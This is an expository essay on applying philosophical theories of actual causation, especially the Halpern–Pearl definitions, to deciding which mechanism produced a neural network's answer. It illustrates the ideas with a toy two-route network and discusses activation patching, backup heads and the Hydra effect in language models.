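# Theories of actual causation and the mechanism behind a neural network's answer

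## What it means to ask which mechanism produced an answer

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and whatever brought it about. Philosophers have mostly studied it through short stories about thrown rocks and broken bottles. The same relation matters in an artificial neural network whenever more than one part of the network could have produced its answer. Suppose that a language model, a network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, receives "47 + 38 =" and continues with "85". The model could have given this same reply in at least three ways. It may have recalled the sum after seeing it many times in its training data. It may have worked the sum out digit by digit, with a carry. Or both processes may have run at once and led to 85 together.

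Whether a model recalled a sum or calculated it affects how well it will handle new ones. Recall doesn't help with a sum that was missing from the training data, whereas a procedure for addition carries over to new numbers, and only an answer that came from the procedure seems attributable to competence at adding. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) cites earlier experiments by Dziri and colleagues in which models scored well on multi-step problems by relying on pattern matching, which failed when the experimenters varied the problems systematically. The stakes are higher in other cases. A model may refuse a request because it contains a toxic idea, or merely because it mentions some demographic group. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, consider a model that responds to the toxicity itself far more likely to behave safely on new requests. A clinician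 who asks a medical model whether to operate on a patient needs to know that this particular recommendation did not rest on a spurious feature. Wu and Barez (2025) use this example in *Query Circuits* to motivate explanations of single answers.

There is some evidence about how models generally do addition. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) applied linear probes, simple classifiers that read a quantity off a network's internal state, to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. Carries, digits and sums became readable in a regular order as processing went on, which looks more like computation than rote memory. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents causal evidence that separate groups of neurons each produce one digit position of a result. Neither finding settles whether the model computed 85 on this prompt or recalled it, or shows that the question has an answer if both processes ran.

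### The network as a causal model

Theories of actual causation usually start from a structural causal model, which *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) defines compactly. Some variables take their values from outside the model, and every other variable has an equation that computes its value from the values of other variables. A *context* is a choice of values for the outside variables, which determines the values of all the others. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation with a constant, and leaves the other equations unchanged.

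A neural network fits this definition without any idealisation. The prompt is the context, the trained weights supply an equation for each internal number, and the final variables are the scores for the possible next tokens. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat the network's computation graph as the full causal graph from input to output. In medicine or economics, by contrast, researchers have to estimate the equations from data about populations. *From Type to Token* (2026) points out that the best-known definition of actual cause, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, doesn't help with that task because it presupposes a complete model of the individual case. Anyone who has a network's weights already has such a model, and can repeat a run exactly and set any variable to any value. Any remaining difficulty in saying which mechanism produced an answer is therefore not due to missing equations.

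But a large model has billions of these equations, so researchers group them into larger units. A *component* is any part of the network treated as one variable, such as a neuron (a single number within a layer), an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text), the whole output of a layer, or a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of many neurons). A *mechanism* is a chain of components through which an input leads to an output. The field uses the term more loosely. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four senses of "mechanistic". The narrowest requires a causal claim, and the widest covers all research on interpreting AI models. A *circuit* is the subset of components and connections that researchers say carries out a given task.

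Researchers mostly use two kinds of intervention. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value over many texts. *Activation patching* replaces a component's value on one input with its value on another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains patching with a pair of prompts. The experimenter runs "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and stores the internal values. The experimenter then runs "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome", and runs it again with one internal value replaced by the corresponding value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", replacing that one value was enough to cause the shift in that setting.

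Patching can go in either direction, and the two directions test different things. In the terms that Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, adopt, *noising* puts a value from a corrupted input into a normal run and tests whether the component was necessary. *Denoising* restores a normal value in a corrupted run and tests whether the component is sufficient. Either way the result is a difference between two runs. For noising, Mueller and colleagues write it in effect as

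effect of component e on input x = m(x) − m(x, with e set to its alternative value),

where m is whatever measure of the output the experimenter has chosen.

Such interventions can separate two routes cleanly under the right conditions. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on a task with a cue at the start of each prompt. Under one cue, the model had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. Under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table it had memorized. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in layers 1 to 3 impaired copying but not answering from the table, while ablating the blocks of neurons in the same layers did the reverse. But the two rules called for different answers, so only one route led to each answer. Recall and computation both lead to 85,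 so removing one of them may not change the answer.

### Claims about a task and claims about one answer

Philosophers distinguish *type-level* claims about what generally causes an outcome, such as "this head matters for this task", from *token-level* claims about what caused it on one occasion, such as "this head caused this answer". ("Token" here means a single occurrence, not a piece of a word.) Most published circuits rest on type-level evidence, because the usual procedure averages a component's effect over many prompts.

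An average can hide differences between individual answers. The documentation page *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)* gives the example of an attention head whose patching score averages 0.5 over 100 inputs. The head may contribute half an effect on every input, or the full effect on 50 inputs and none on the other 50. In the second case, the claim "this head caused the answer" has good support for half of the answers and none for the rest, although the type-level score is the same.

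The standard deviation of the individual scores would distinguish these two patterns. It would be zero if the head had half its full effect on every prompt, and equal to the mean if the head had its full effect on half the prompts and none on the rest. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured this spread for the connections between components in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, by computing every effect exactly on every input. The standard deviation was often close to half the mean. Real connections therefore tend to fall between the two patterns, and an average effect is a poor guide to the effect on any one prompt. The fast approximations that most studies use in place of exact patching gave even more variable scores, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

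Some of this variation follows the form of the prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in a much-studied task, where the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters according to the order of the names. One important attention head took part in both but received markedly different signals in each. When the right name came second, several earlier heads had marked it as the second item of a pair. When it came first, the model relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A type-level statement about "the" circuit for this task ignores the difference between the two clusters.

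Different circuits do not necessarily reflect different mechanisms, though. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted a circuit for a simple copying task three times, each time from a comparable sample of prompts. In the largest model they tested, Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27 percent of the connections appeared in all three circuits, yet each circuit performed about as well on the other samples as on its own. Much of the difference between circuits may come from the search procedure, which has to keep some workable connections and drop others. Franco and colleagues offer better evidence than a structural difference alone, since they also describe what the signals carry, but they rely on a language model as judge for these descriptions and call them suggestive.

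Studying one prompt instead of many is not enough to establish a token-level causal claim either. Wu and Barez look for a "query circuit", a small part of the network that reproduces the model's behaviour on a single question. For questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, they found circuits with 1.3 percent of the model's connections that recovered about 60 percent of its performance on average. This finding is about sufficiency, and a spare mechanism that could have produced the answer but did not on this occasion might pass the same test.

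### What the outcome is

Asking what caused a model's answer requires specifying the effect, because "the model's answer" can mean at least three things: the token chosen, the probability the model gave that token, or the token's margin over a rival. The margin is usually a *logit difference*, the gap between the raw scores the network assigns to two tokens before converting scores into probabilities. Raising e to the power of this gap gives the ratio of the two probabilities. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average gap of about 3.5 between the right name and the wrong one in the task with Mary and John, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable.

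These measures can give different results. With only two candidate tokens, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 raises the probability of the favoured token from 50 to 88 percent. Raising it from 5 to 7 raises the probability from 99.3 to 99.9 percent, a change most experimenters would overlook. If the model always picks the likelier token, neither change replaces one answer with another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that, in tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the last token of the subject's name appeared more important when patching effects were measured by probability than by logit difference.

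Strobel and colleagues define the outcome as a set of acceptable output values, and they call the set a modelling choice. The outcome holds as long as the network's output stays in the set. In their example, a bank's network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66. If the outcome is "high risk", meaning a score of 0.5 or more, it still holds after a change that lowers the score to 0.55. If the outcome is "a score within 0.05 of the actual one", it no longer holds after the same change. The verdict about what caused the outcome may therefore differ, even though the network and the intervention are the same.

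### The two-route network

A very small invented network illustrates the remaining difficulty. It has a recall route and a computing route, each of which can push towards the correct sum. R is 1 when the recall route holds the right sum and 0 otherwise, and C is defined the same way for the computing route. The total push towards the right token is z. The answer is right (Y = 1) when z is at least 3 and wrong (Y = 0) otherwise. Four versions of the network differ only in how the routes combine.

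| Version | Equations | z in the actual run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Either suffices | z = 4R + 4C | 8 |
| 2. Backup | RW = R; CW = C and not RW; z = 4·RW + 4·CW | 4 |
| 3. Both needed | z = 2R + 2C | 4 |
| 4. Switch | RW = S; CW = not S; z = 4·RW + 4·CW | 4 |

RW and CW are each a single variable. RW is 1 when the recall route writes its sum to the output, and CW is 1 when the computing route does. In version 2, the computing route writes only if the recall route has not. In version 4, a switch S selects the route, and both routes hold the right sum, so R and C do not appear in the equations. In the actual run, R, C and S are all 1, and the answer is right in every version.

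Version 1 is a case of *overdetermination*, in which two causes operate at once and either would have been enough alone. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with a story from the philosopher Ned Hall in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. Version 2 is a case of *preemption*, in which Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Language models have something similar in backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when researchers ablate others.

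### The but-for test

The simplest test counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Mueller traces the idea to David Hume in 1748 and to David Lewis, who gave it a precise form in 1973. We can run the test on the two-route network by setting one variable to 0, recomputing everything that depends on it, and checking whether Y is still 1. Single ablations and noising apply the same test to real networks.

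In version 3 the test works as hoped. Setting R to 0 lowers z from 4 to 2 and makes the answer wrong, and setting C to 0 does the same, so both routes are but-for causes.

In version 1, setting R to 0 lowers z from 8 to 4, which is still above the threshold. Setting C to 0 has the same result. Neither route is a but-for cause of the right answer, although nothing else in the network contributed to it.

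The test gives the same result in version 2, but for a different reason. Setting R to 0 makes RW 0, which releases the backup. CW then changes from 0 to 1, z is again 4, and the answer is right. Setting RW to 0 directly also releases the backup. Setting C to 0 changes nothing else, since the computing route was not writing. The recall route therefore fails the test even though it supplied all of the push in the actual run. In version 4, the switch fails the test but RW passes, because with S still at 1, setting RW to 0 leaves CW at 0 and z drops to 0.

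As Mueller notes, Lewis held that dependence of this sort is sufficient for causation but not necessary, so the bottle's breaking can still have a cause without it. He extended the account to chains of dependence. Halpern and Pearl handle such cases by holding certain other variables fixed, as a *witness*, while changing the candidate cause.

Setting R and C to 0 together makes the answer wrong in versions 1 and 2, so the answer depends on the pair. But even trying all four combinations in the two-route network shows only that the right answer needed at least one of the two routes, not which of them produced it. Testing every set of components also becomes impractical in larger networks. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a complete causal account of n components requires 2^n runs of the network, which is more than 10^43 runs for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small.

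Choosing a finer outcome helps with version 1. If we explain the size of the push instead of the right answer, R and C each pass, because removing either one lowers z from 8 to 4. Mueller thinks that many apparent duplicates in language models are additive in this way, so that each has a measurable effect. A finer outcome doesn't help with version 2, where z is 4 with or without the recall route. It also changes what is being explained, since a cause of the answer's being right by a wide margin need not be a cause of its being right.

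Denoising also has limits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes two small circuits, one in which a component C is active when A *or* B is, and one in which it needs A *and* B. In the "or" circuit, noising A or B alone has no effect, whereas denoising either one does; in the "and" circuit the pattern is reversed. Versions 1 and 3 of the two-route network behave the same way. In a run of version 1 where R and C are both 0, restoring either route alone corrects the answer, which shows that each route can produce it. Version 2 gives exactly the same results as version 1, since noising R or C alone changes no answer in either version and denoising either one corrects the answer in both. Yet both routes pushed in the actual run of version 1, while the computing route wrote nothing in the actual run of version 2. That difference lies in the value of CW, which the experiments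 on R, C and Y leave out.

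## The Halpern–Pearl definition applied to network components

In versions 1 and 2 of the two-route network, the recall route fails the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl's definition repeats the test with some variables, called the witness, held fixed. Under this definition, an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it under some permitted witness. Halpern and Pearl published the definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern changed it again in 2015. The three definitions differ in which values the fixed variables may take.

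### The three conditions

Suppose that a set of variables X has the values x in the actual run, and that φ is the outcome to explain, for instance "the answer is 85". As Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets it out, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

1. Factuality: X = x and φ both hold in the actual run.
2. Dependence under a witness: there are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables with values w, such that setting X to x′ and W to w makes φ false.
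3. Minimality: no smaller part of X satisfies both factuality and dependence.

Minimality removes padding. Without it, Halpern notes, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

Dependence is too easy to satisfy if W may take any values. In version 3 of the network, setting R to 0 makes the answer wrong whatever else happens, so any idle component would pass with R = 0 as its witness. The 2001 definition therefore adds a sufficiency check. With X back at its actual value and W still at w, φ must hold, and it must continue to hold when any of the remaining variables return to their actual values.

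A story about a prisoner showed that this check was too weak. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner with his own gun. Under the 2001 version, A's loading of the gun counts as a cause of the death, because the death depends on it in the situation where B shoots and C does not. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, tightened the check by requiring that φ also hold when only some of the variables in W take their new values. If C does not shoot and B behaves as he actually did, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so A's act is no longer a cause. A network could have the same structure if one head retrieved a memorized sum that a closed gate then kept from the output, while another route supplied the answer. Only the 2001 version would count the head's retrieval as a cause of the answer.

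Halpern's 2015 version replaces the sufficiency check with the simpler rule that the variables in W must keep their actual values, so an experimenter may freeze them but not change them. Halpern and Pearl considered this restriction in 2005 and rejected it because they thought some genuine causes show up only when other variables take values they did not actually have. Halpern proves that any part of a cause in the 2015 version is a cause in the two earlier ones, so the 2015 version is the strictest. All three agree about but-for causes, which need no witness. Halpern does not claim to have shown that any version is the right one. The case for each rests on how well it fits people's judgments about examples, and few people have firm judgments about whether an attention head caused an answer.

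### The verdicts on the two-route network

In version 3, z = 2R + 2C and a right answer needs z to be at least 3. Each route is a but-for cause, and therefore a cause under both the 2005 and the 2015 definitions. The pair is not a further cause, because it isn't minimal.

In version 1, where z = 4R + 4C, the two definitions identify different causes. The 2005 definition lets us set C to 0 and then vary R. The total push is 0 and the answer is wrong when R is 0, but the push is at least 4 and the answer is right when R is 1, even if C returns to 1. Recall is therefore a cause, and so is computation by the same argument. The 2015 definition requires any variable frozen in the witness to keep its actual value, so C can only be frozen at 1. This keeps z at 4 or more, so changing R alone doesn't change the answer. Setting both R and C to 0 makes the answer wrong, but setting only one of them to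 0 does not, so the cause is the pair. Halpern calls each member *part of a cause* and suggests that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to such parts.

Single ablations could not distinguish version 2 from version 1. In version 2, if we freeze CW at its actual value of 0 and set R to 0, RW becomes 0, the backup cannot replace it, z falls from 4 to 0, and the answer is wrong. Because CW kept its actual value, recall is a cause under both the 2005 and 2015 definitions. Computation is not a cause under either definition. Under the 2015 definition, freezing variables cannot make the answer depend on C while the recall route keeps writing. Under the 2005 definition, we can set R to 0, which makes the answer depend on C, but C then fails the sufficiency check because returning CW to its actual value of 0 makes the answer wrong even when C is 1.

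| Version | 2005 definition | 2015 definition | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Either suffices | R and C are each a cause | Only the pair is a cause | 2005: the other route, set to 0; 2015: none needed |
| 2. Backup | R is a cause, C is not | R is a cause, C is not | CW, held at 0 |
| 3. Both needed | R and C are each a cause | R and C are each a cause | None needed |

So the definition distinguishes recall from computation in version 2, where only one of them produced the answer, and treats them alike in version 1, where both contributed equally. It can do so only because CW is one of the model's variables. In version 4, the same witness makes the switch S a cause of the right answer, a verdict that Lee and Bareinboim (2026) consider wrong in *Productive Actual Causation*.

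The 2015 definition separates version 1 from version 3, which look identical under the 2005 one. It also avoids an odd result about voting. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2 with a third candidate on the ballot, the earlier definitions count the two people who voted against A as causes of A's victory, because they could have tipped a different, closer race towards the third candidate. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so it always has more than two options. Under the 2005 definition, a head that pushed towards a wrong answer could therefore be a cause of the right one.

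Being part of a cause in the 2015 sense is a weak status, however. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned. The 2005 definition makes the antidote a cause of the drinker's survival, while the 2015 definition makes it only part of a cause, the other part being the absence of poison. A network may well contain heads that would suppress a certain mistake if it arose. On a prompt where the mistake doesn't arise, such a head is part of a cause of the right answer, and so is a route in version 1 that pushed hard towards that answer.

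### The conditions as operations on a network

An experimenter can check each condition of the 2015 definition on a real network. To check factuality, the experimenter runs the model once on the prompt and records the answer and the value of every component. To test dependence, the experimenter chooses a candidate component, an alternative value for it, and a set of other components to freeze, then runs the model again on the same prompt. In this second run, the candidate takes the alternative value, the frozen components keep their recorded values, and everything else is recomputed. If the answer changes, the candidate satisfies dependence. If the candidate consists of several components, minimality requires the same search for each smaller combination of them, to confirm that none satisfies dependence.

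An ordinary ablation is this experiment with no other components frozen. Mueller argues that methods of this kind will systematically miss causes when several similar ones act at once. Freezing other components only partly solves this problem. It prevents a backup from responding to the ablation, by keeping it as inactive as it was in the original run. But a duplicate that was already active stays active when frozen and still hides the candidate's effect. Finding duplicates under the 2015 definition requires ablating several components together.

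The 2005 definition would let the experimenter ablate the duplicate first and then test the candidate, which is closer to what researchers might try by instinct. But its sufficiency check can require many runs, because each component in W may take its new value or be left alone, and each component outside W, other than the candidate, may return to its actual value or be left alone. For one head in GPT-2 small, checking a single proposed witness could require 2^143 runs, half as many as testing every combination of heads.

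Factuality requires only that the component had the value in question, which can be zero. The documentation page *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)* wrongly takes it to mean that the component must be active on the input. In Halpern and Pearl's example, a doctor forgets to treat a patient on Monday, and this omission is a cause of the patient's still being ill on Tuesday. If the model had variables for the hospital's other 99 doctors, their failures to treat him would be causes too. A network's computation graph has a variable for every component, so the inactivity of any component that could have changed the answer may be a cause of it, depending on what other values the component could have taken.

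### Choosing the "off" value

The definition requires that *some* alternative value of the candidate changes the outcome, and whoever builds the model decides which values are possible. In version 2, suppose that CW can also be −1, where −1 means that the computing route pushes against the right answer. Setting CW to −1 gives z = 4 − 4 = 0, so the computing route's inactivity (CW = 0) becomes a but-for cause of the right answer. Activations in a real network are unbounded or nearly so, and a large enough value in almost any component with a path to the output could probably change the token. Without some restriction on the allowed values, then, nearly every component would be a cause.

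Experimenters restrict the choice to one "off" value, usually zero, the component's average, or its value on another input. Mechanistic Validity's *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* correctly counts all three as interventions in the formal sense, so the formalism gives no reason to prefer one of them.

The verdicts can differ, even in the two-route network. Suppose that each route holds the right sum on half of all prompts, so its average value is 0.5, and use this average as the "off" value. In version 3, turning off R gives z = 1 + 2 = 3, which is just enough for a right answer, but turning off both routes gives 2, which is too low. Under the 2015 definition, the cause is now the pair of routes, whereas each route was a cause on its own when the "off" value was zero. In version 1, turning off both routes leaves z at 4, so neither route is even part of a cause. The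 verdict for version 2 is unchanged, because the push falls from 4 to 2 when CW is frozen at 0.

Replacing the recall route's value with its value on another input, such as "47 + 39 =", removes a push towards 85 and may also add one towards 86. The experiment then supports a contrastive claim, that the route's holding 85 *rather than 86* caused the answer. Halpern and Pearl show how to add such contrasts to the definition. In their example, Susan's running rather than walking to her music class caused her to fall. On one reading, this means that running was a cause and that she would not have fallen had she walked.

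There is also a practical argument for using similar prompts. The essay *how to think about activation patching* describes a model as a huge number of circuits, many of them active on any given input, including very general ones such as those that detect English text. Zeroing a component may also disrupt some of these circuits, whereas replacing its value with one from a similar prompt should leave most of them unaffected. The result is easier to interpret, but it applies only to the difference between the two chosen prompts.

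A component's status can also depend on the "off" value of a different component. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes a poisoning in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, the 2015 definition makes Julie's dose the cause, and Jane's is not part of any cause. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, the cause is the two doses together, so Jane's is part of it even though she did the same thing.

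The same happens in a network with one weak route and one strong one, say z = 2R + 4C with the threshold still at 3. If C can only be 0 or 1, setting it to 0 leaves z at 2, so C is a cause by itself and R is no part of any cause. If the only alternative for C is its average of 0.5, setting it to that value leaves z at 4 and the answer is still right. Only setting R to 0 as well brings z down to 2, so R is now part of a cause. The 2005 definition has the same weakness, since it counts R as a cause if C can be 0.5 but not if C can only be 0 or 1. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why the status of what Jane did should depend on options that Julie did not take. He proposes that a possible cause should count as preempted only if there is independent evidence that something blocked it. Version 2 provides such evidence, since CW was 0. In the network with a weak route, nothing blocked R, and its contribution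 reached the output. The objection seems hard to answer for networks, because an experimenter learns nothing about R by choosing zero rather than the average for C.

Continuous activations cause trouble even after the experimenter has chosen how to turn a component off. Halpern's presentation assumes that each variable has finitely many values, so a search can in principle try them all. Strobel and colleagues point out that with real numbers, someone has to specify which interventions are admissible and what "minimal" means. For example, a minimal cause might be the one that involves the fewest components or the one that requires the smallest change. Allowing each component only two values, actual and "off", makes the problem finite again, but is subject to all the problems described above.

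### States the network never enters

In the witness that settled version 2, R is 0, C is 1 and CW is frozen at 0, so neither route writes, even though the computing route holds the right sum. No prompt could produce this combination, because the equation for CW rules it out. Halpern and Pearl explicitly allow such situations, and describe them as some mechanisms breaking down while the context stays the same. This is harmless in the two-route network, because the equation for z applies to any values of RW and CW. The equations of a trained network also apply to any values, but training has shaped the network's behaviour only on combinations that actually arise. When a later layer receives the outputs of a frozen component and an ablated one together, the answer may reflect how that layer happens to respond to something it never received in training. *Addressing divergent representations from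 causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this kind of departure from a network's normal internal states.

Such states can also produce plainly wrong verdicts. In another of Halpern's stories, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. Every version of the definition makes the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, since if the poison is frozen in place, the victim lives only with the antidote. A network counterpart would be a component A that activates a harmful component B and also cancels B's effect, as in z = 4 − 4B + 4A with B = A. Ablating A leaves z at 4, so A makes no difference to the answer. But freezing B at 1 and ablating A lowers z to 0, so the definition counts A as a cause.

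Halpern's remedy for this case is to discount witnesses that describe abnormal situations. For networks, the obvious reading of "abnormal" would be a state that the network never enters, but a rule against such states would exclude too much. It would rule out CW = 0 as a witness in version 2, which the 2015 definition needs to count recall as a cause. The 2005 definition could still count recall as a cause by using C = 0 as its witness, since a prompt on which neither route holds the sum is possible. But it needs the impossible state to show that computation is *not* a cause. Under either definition, the experiment that distinguishes the two routes requires the backup to stay inactive when it would normally take over.

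### The cost of finding actual causes

An exact search must assign each component one of three roles: changed as part of the candidate cause, frozen as part of the witness, or left to follow its equation. With two values per component, n components give at most 3^n combinations. The four components in version 2 (R, C, RW and CW) give 3^4 − 2^4 = 65, leaving out the combinations in which nothing changes. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small give about 5 × 10^68. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) works with models from DistilGPT2, which has 72 attention heads, to GPT2-xl, which has 1,200. GPT2-xl would give more than 10^572 combinations, even without its neurons.

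Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete. Checking a proposed witness takes only one run of the model, but no known method finds a witness quickly in every case, and there probably isn't one. When the candidate may be a set of variables, checking minimality requires a further search, which raises the complexity to D1P. The 2005 definition is harder to check because each proposed witness requires exponentially many sufficiency checks. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) places it one level higher, in D2P. (Strobel and colleagues attribute the D2P result to the 2015 definition, but it applies to the 2005 one.) These results describe the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to analyze.

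Strobel, Azeem and Leue have taken exact search furthest for neural networks, though they look for causes among input features, not internal components. They assume a structural causal model, separate from the network, of how the features depend on one another. In their loan example, the features include high income, high expenses, negative cashflow and unsecured exposure. Their algorithm finds every minimal cause of the score under the 2015 definition.

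The algorithm saves time by examining many witnesses at once. For each candidate, it starts without deciding which of the other features follow their equations and which stay frozen, and computes the lowest and highest scores these choices could give. If every score in that range gives the original outcome, no witness can work and the algorithm drops the candidate. If every score gives a different outcome, the candidate passes. Otherwise, the algorithm picks one undecided feature, tries both options for it in turn, and recomputes the range each time. It tests smaller candidates first and skips any set that contains a known cause, which guarantees minimality.

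The loan example shows why witnesses are needed. Removing the applicant's high expenses lowers the risk score from 0.66 to 0.41, which no longer counts as high risk, so high expenses are a but-for cause. Removing the negative cashflow does not lower the score enough, because for this applicant the equations then switch on unsecured exposure. With unsecured exposure frozen at its actual value, "no", removing the negative cashflow does change the classification, so negative cashflow is also a cause. This example has the same structure as version 2, with unsecured exposure as the backup.

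In their main experiment, Strobel and colleagues generated random causal models with between 6 and 34 yes-or-no variables, and trained networks to predict a score from them. The outcome was a score within 0.3 of the actual one, on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran nine cases at each size with a limit of 180 seconds. The algorithm finished every case up to 28 variables. At 28 variables there are about 2.3 × 10^13 combinations, and the median time was 34.5 seconds. A third of the cases ran out of time at 30 variables, and all of them did at 34. Brute force worked up to 20 variables and failed from 22 on. Wherever both methods finished, they found the same causes.

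Of the 115 completed runs, 68.7 percent had more than one minimal cause, 13.0 percent had exactly one, and 18.3 percent had none. The search can change any set of features and freeze the rest, so it covers every possible input. A run therefore has no cause when no input would have moved the score by more than 0.3. If the outcome had been defined more narrowly, these runs might well have had causes.

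Strobel and colleagues treat several minimal causes as independent reasons for a prediction, and warn that reporting only one would hide the others. But the two thirds of predictions with several minimal causes did not necessarily come about in more than one way. In the two-route network, the number of minimal causes among the routes is a poor guide to the number of working mechanisms. In version 1, either route could produce the answer alone, but the only minimal cause is the pair. Version 3 has two minimal causes, which work only together. The single active route in version 2 also contains two, R and RW, because each link in a chain can qualify. The sizes of the causes may be more informative. A search limited to causes of at most eight features would have found only 59.4 percent of them, so many outcomes changed only when a large group of features changed together. Similarly, if a language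 model had ten duplicate mechanisms for an answer, each sufficient alone, the 2015 definition would give a single cause with ten members, and a search that stopped at smaller sets would miss it.

They also found that, with the causal model fixed at 10 variables, increasing the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units hardly changed the running time. This is because the network only turns features into a score, and its units are not candidate causes. If they were, each added unit would add a variable and could triple the number of combinations. The algorithm reaches 28 variables, far fewer than the 72 heads of DistilGPT2. Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm uses their own definition, and they tested it on up to 20 variables. Its running time grows only polynomially when each variable has few direct inputs and the chains are short. Transformers don't fit that condition well, because a component in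 a late layer can read from nearly everything before it.

Sampling witnesses is faster than trying them all, but less certain. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) draw witnesses at random and estimate how often they reveal a dependence, rather than asking whether any witness does. They prove that under certain conditions the resulting score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. In one benchmark, looking only at small witnesses reduced accuracy only slightly, because adding variables to a successful witness never stopped it from revealing the dependence. But sampling can miss a dependence that only a few rare witnesses reveal, and in the worst case finding it takes as long as trying every witness.

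### Work on internal components

Several projects come close to applying the definition inside a network. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) uses a simplified version of it to explain the decisions of image classifiers, but the causes are parts of the image. *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022) treats hidden neurons as variables in a structural causal model to find the ones responsible for a fault, but scores them by their average causal effect, a type-level measure. *What caused what?* (2017) develops a separate, quantitative account of actual causation and suggests that such an account could help identify why a network misclassified an image. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), on finding circuits in language models whose components interact, cites Halpern's book on actual causality.

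The A11 page has the most explicit plan, which is to test attention heads one input at a time on the task with Mary and John and report how often each head is an actual cause. The script is still a stub, and the page's dependence condition needs correcting before anyone runs it, because it allows the witness to take any values, as the 2001 and 2005 versions do, but omits the sufficiency check. On version 2 of the two-route network, that would make the idle computing route a cause, since the answer depends on C once R is 0. The page also suggests a shortcut, which is to ablate all the other components and restore them one by one until the candidate makes a difference. This could produce the same error by activating a backup, which would then be counted as a cause of the answer.

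Applying the full definition to a language model's internal components thus seems to have been proposed but not yet done. Researchers could run an exact test on a small scale if they first grouped a circuit into two or three dozen components with two values each. They would have to keep a backup in a separate group from the mechanism it backs up, because a variable that merged the two could not play the role of CW in version 2.

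## Duplicate and backup mechanisms in language models

Removing a component is a fairly safe test of whether it mattered only if the model contains nothing like versions 1 and 2 of the two-route network. In 2022 researchers found something like version 2 in trained models, though they still disagree about how much of it is a real backup and how much is a by-product of the removal. There is less evidence for anything like version 1, where both routes act at once.

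### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. Their circuit has 26 attention heads. Some mark "John" as a repeated name, and three *name-mover heads* then copy the other name to the output.

To check that they had not missed any heads of this kind, Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This average keeps information about grammar but not about which name is right. The average logit difference between the two names fell by only 5 percent, although they had expected the model to fail at the task. They then searched the altered network for heads that now affected the output directly, and called the eight with the strongest effects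 *backup name-mover heads*.

The surviving answer doesn't by itself show that these heads began supporting "Mary" only after the removal, since they might have done so all along, as in version 1. Wang and colleagues therefore looked at what the eight heads did before the removal. Four closely resembled name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, which should leave the gap between the names roughly unchanged. The other two mostly copied "John". So a backup head may already produce substantial output in the intact network, but with little net effect on the choice of name.

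Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so it learns not to depend on any one of them. A study of a larger model soon showed that similar behaviour can arise without dropout.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and compared two measures of the layer's importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer adds to the score of the model's preferred token, with all other layers held fixed. The *total effect* is how much that score changes when later layers can respond to the replacement.

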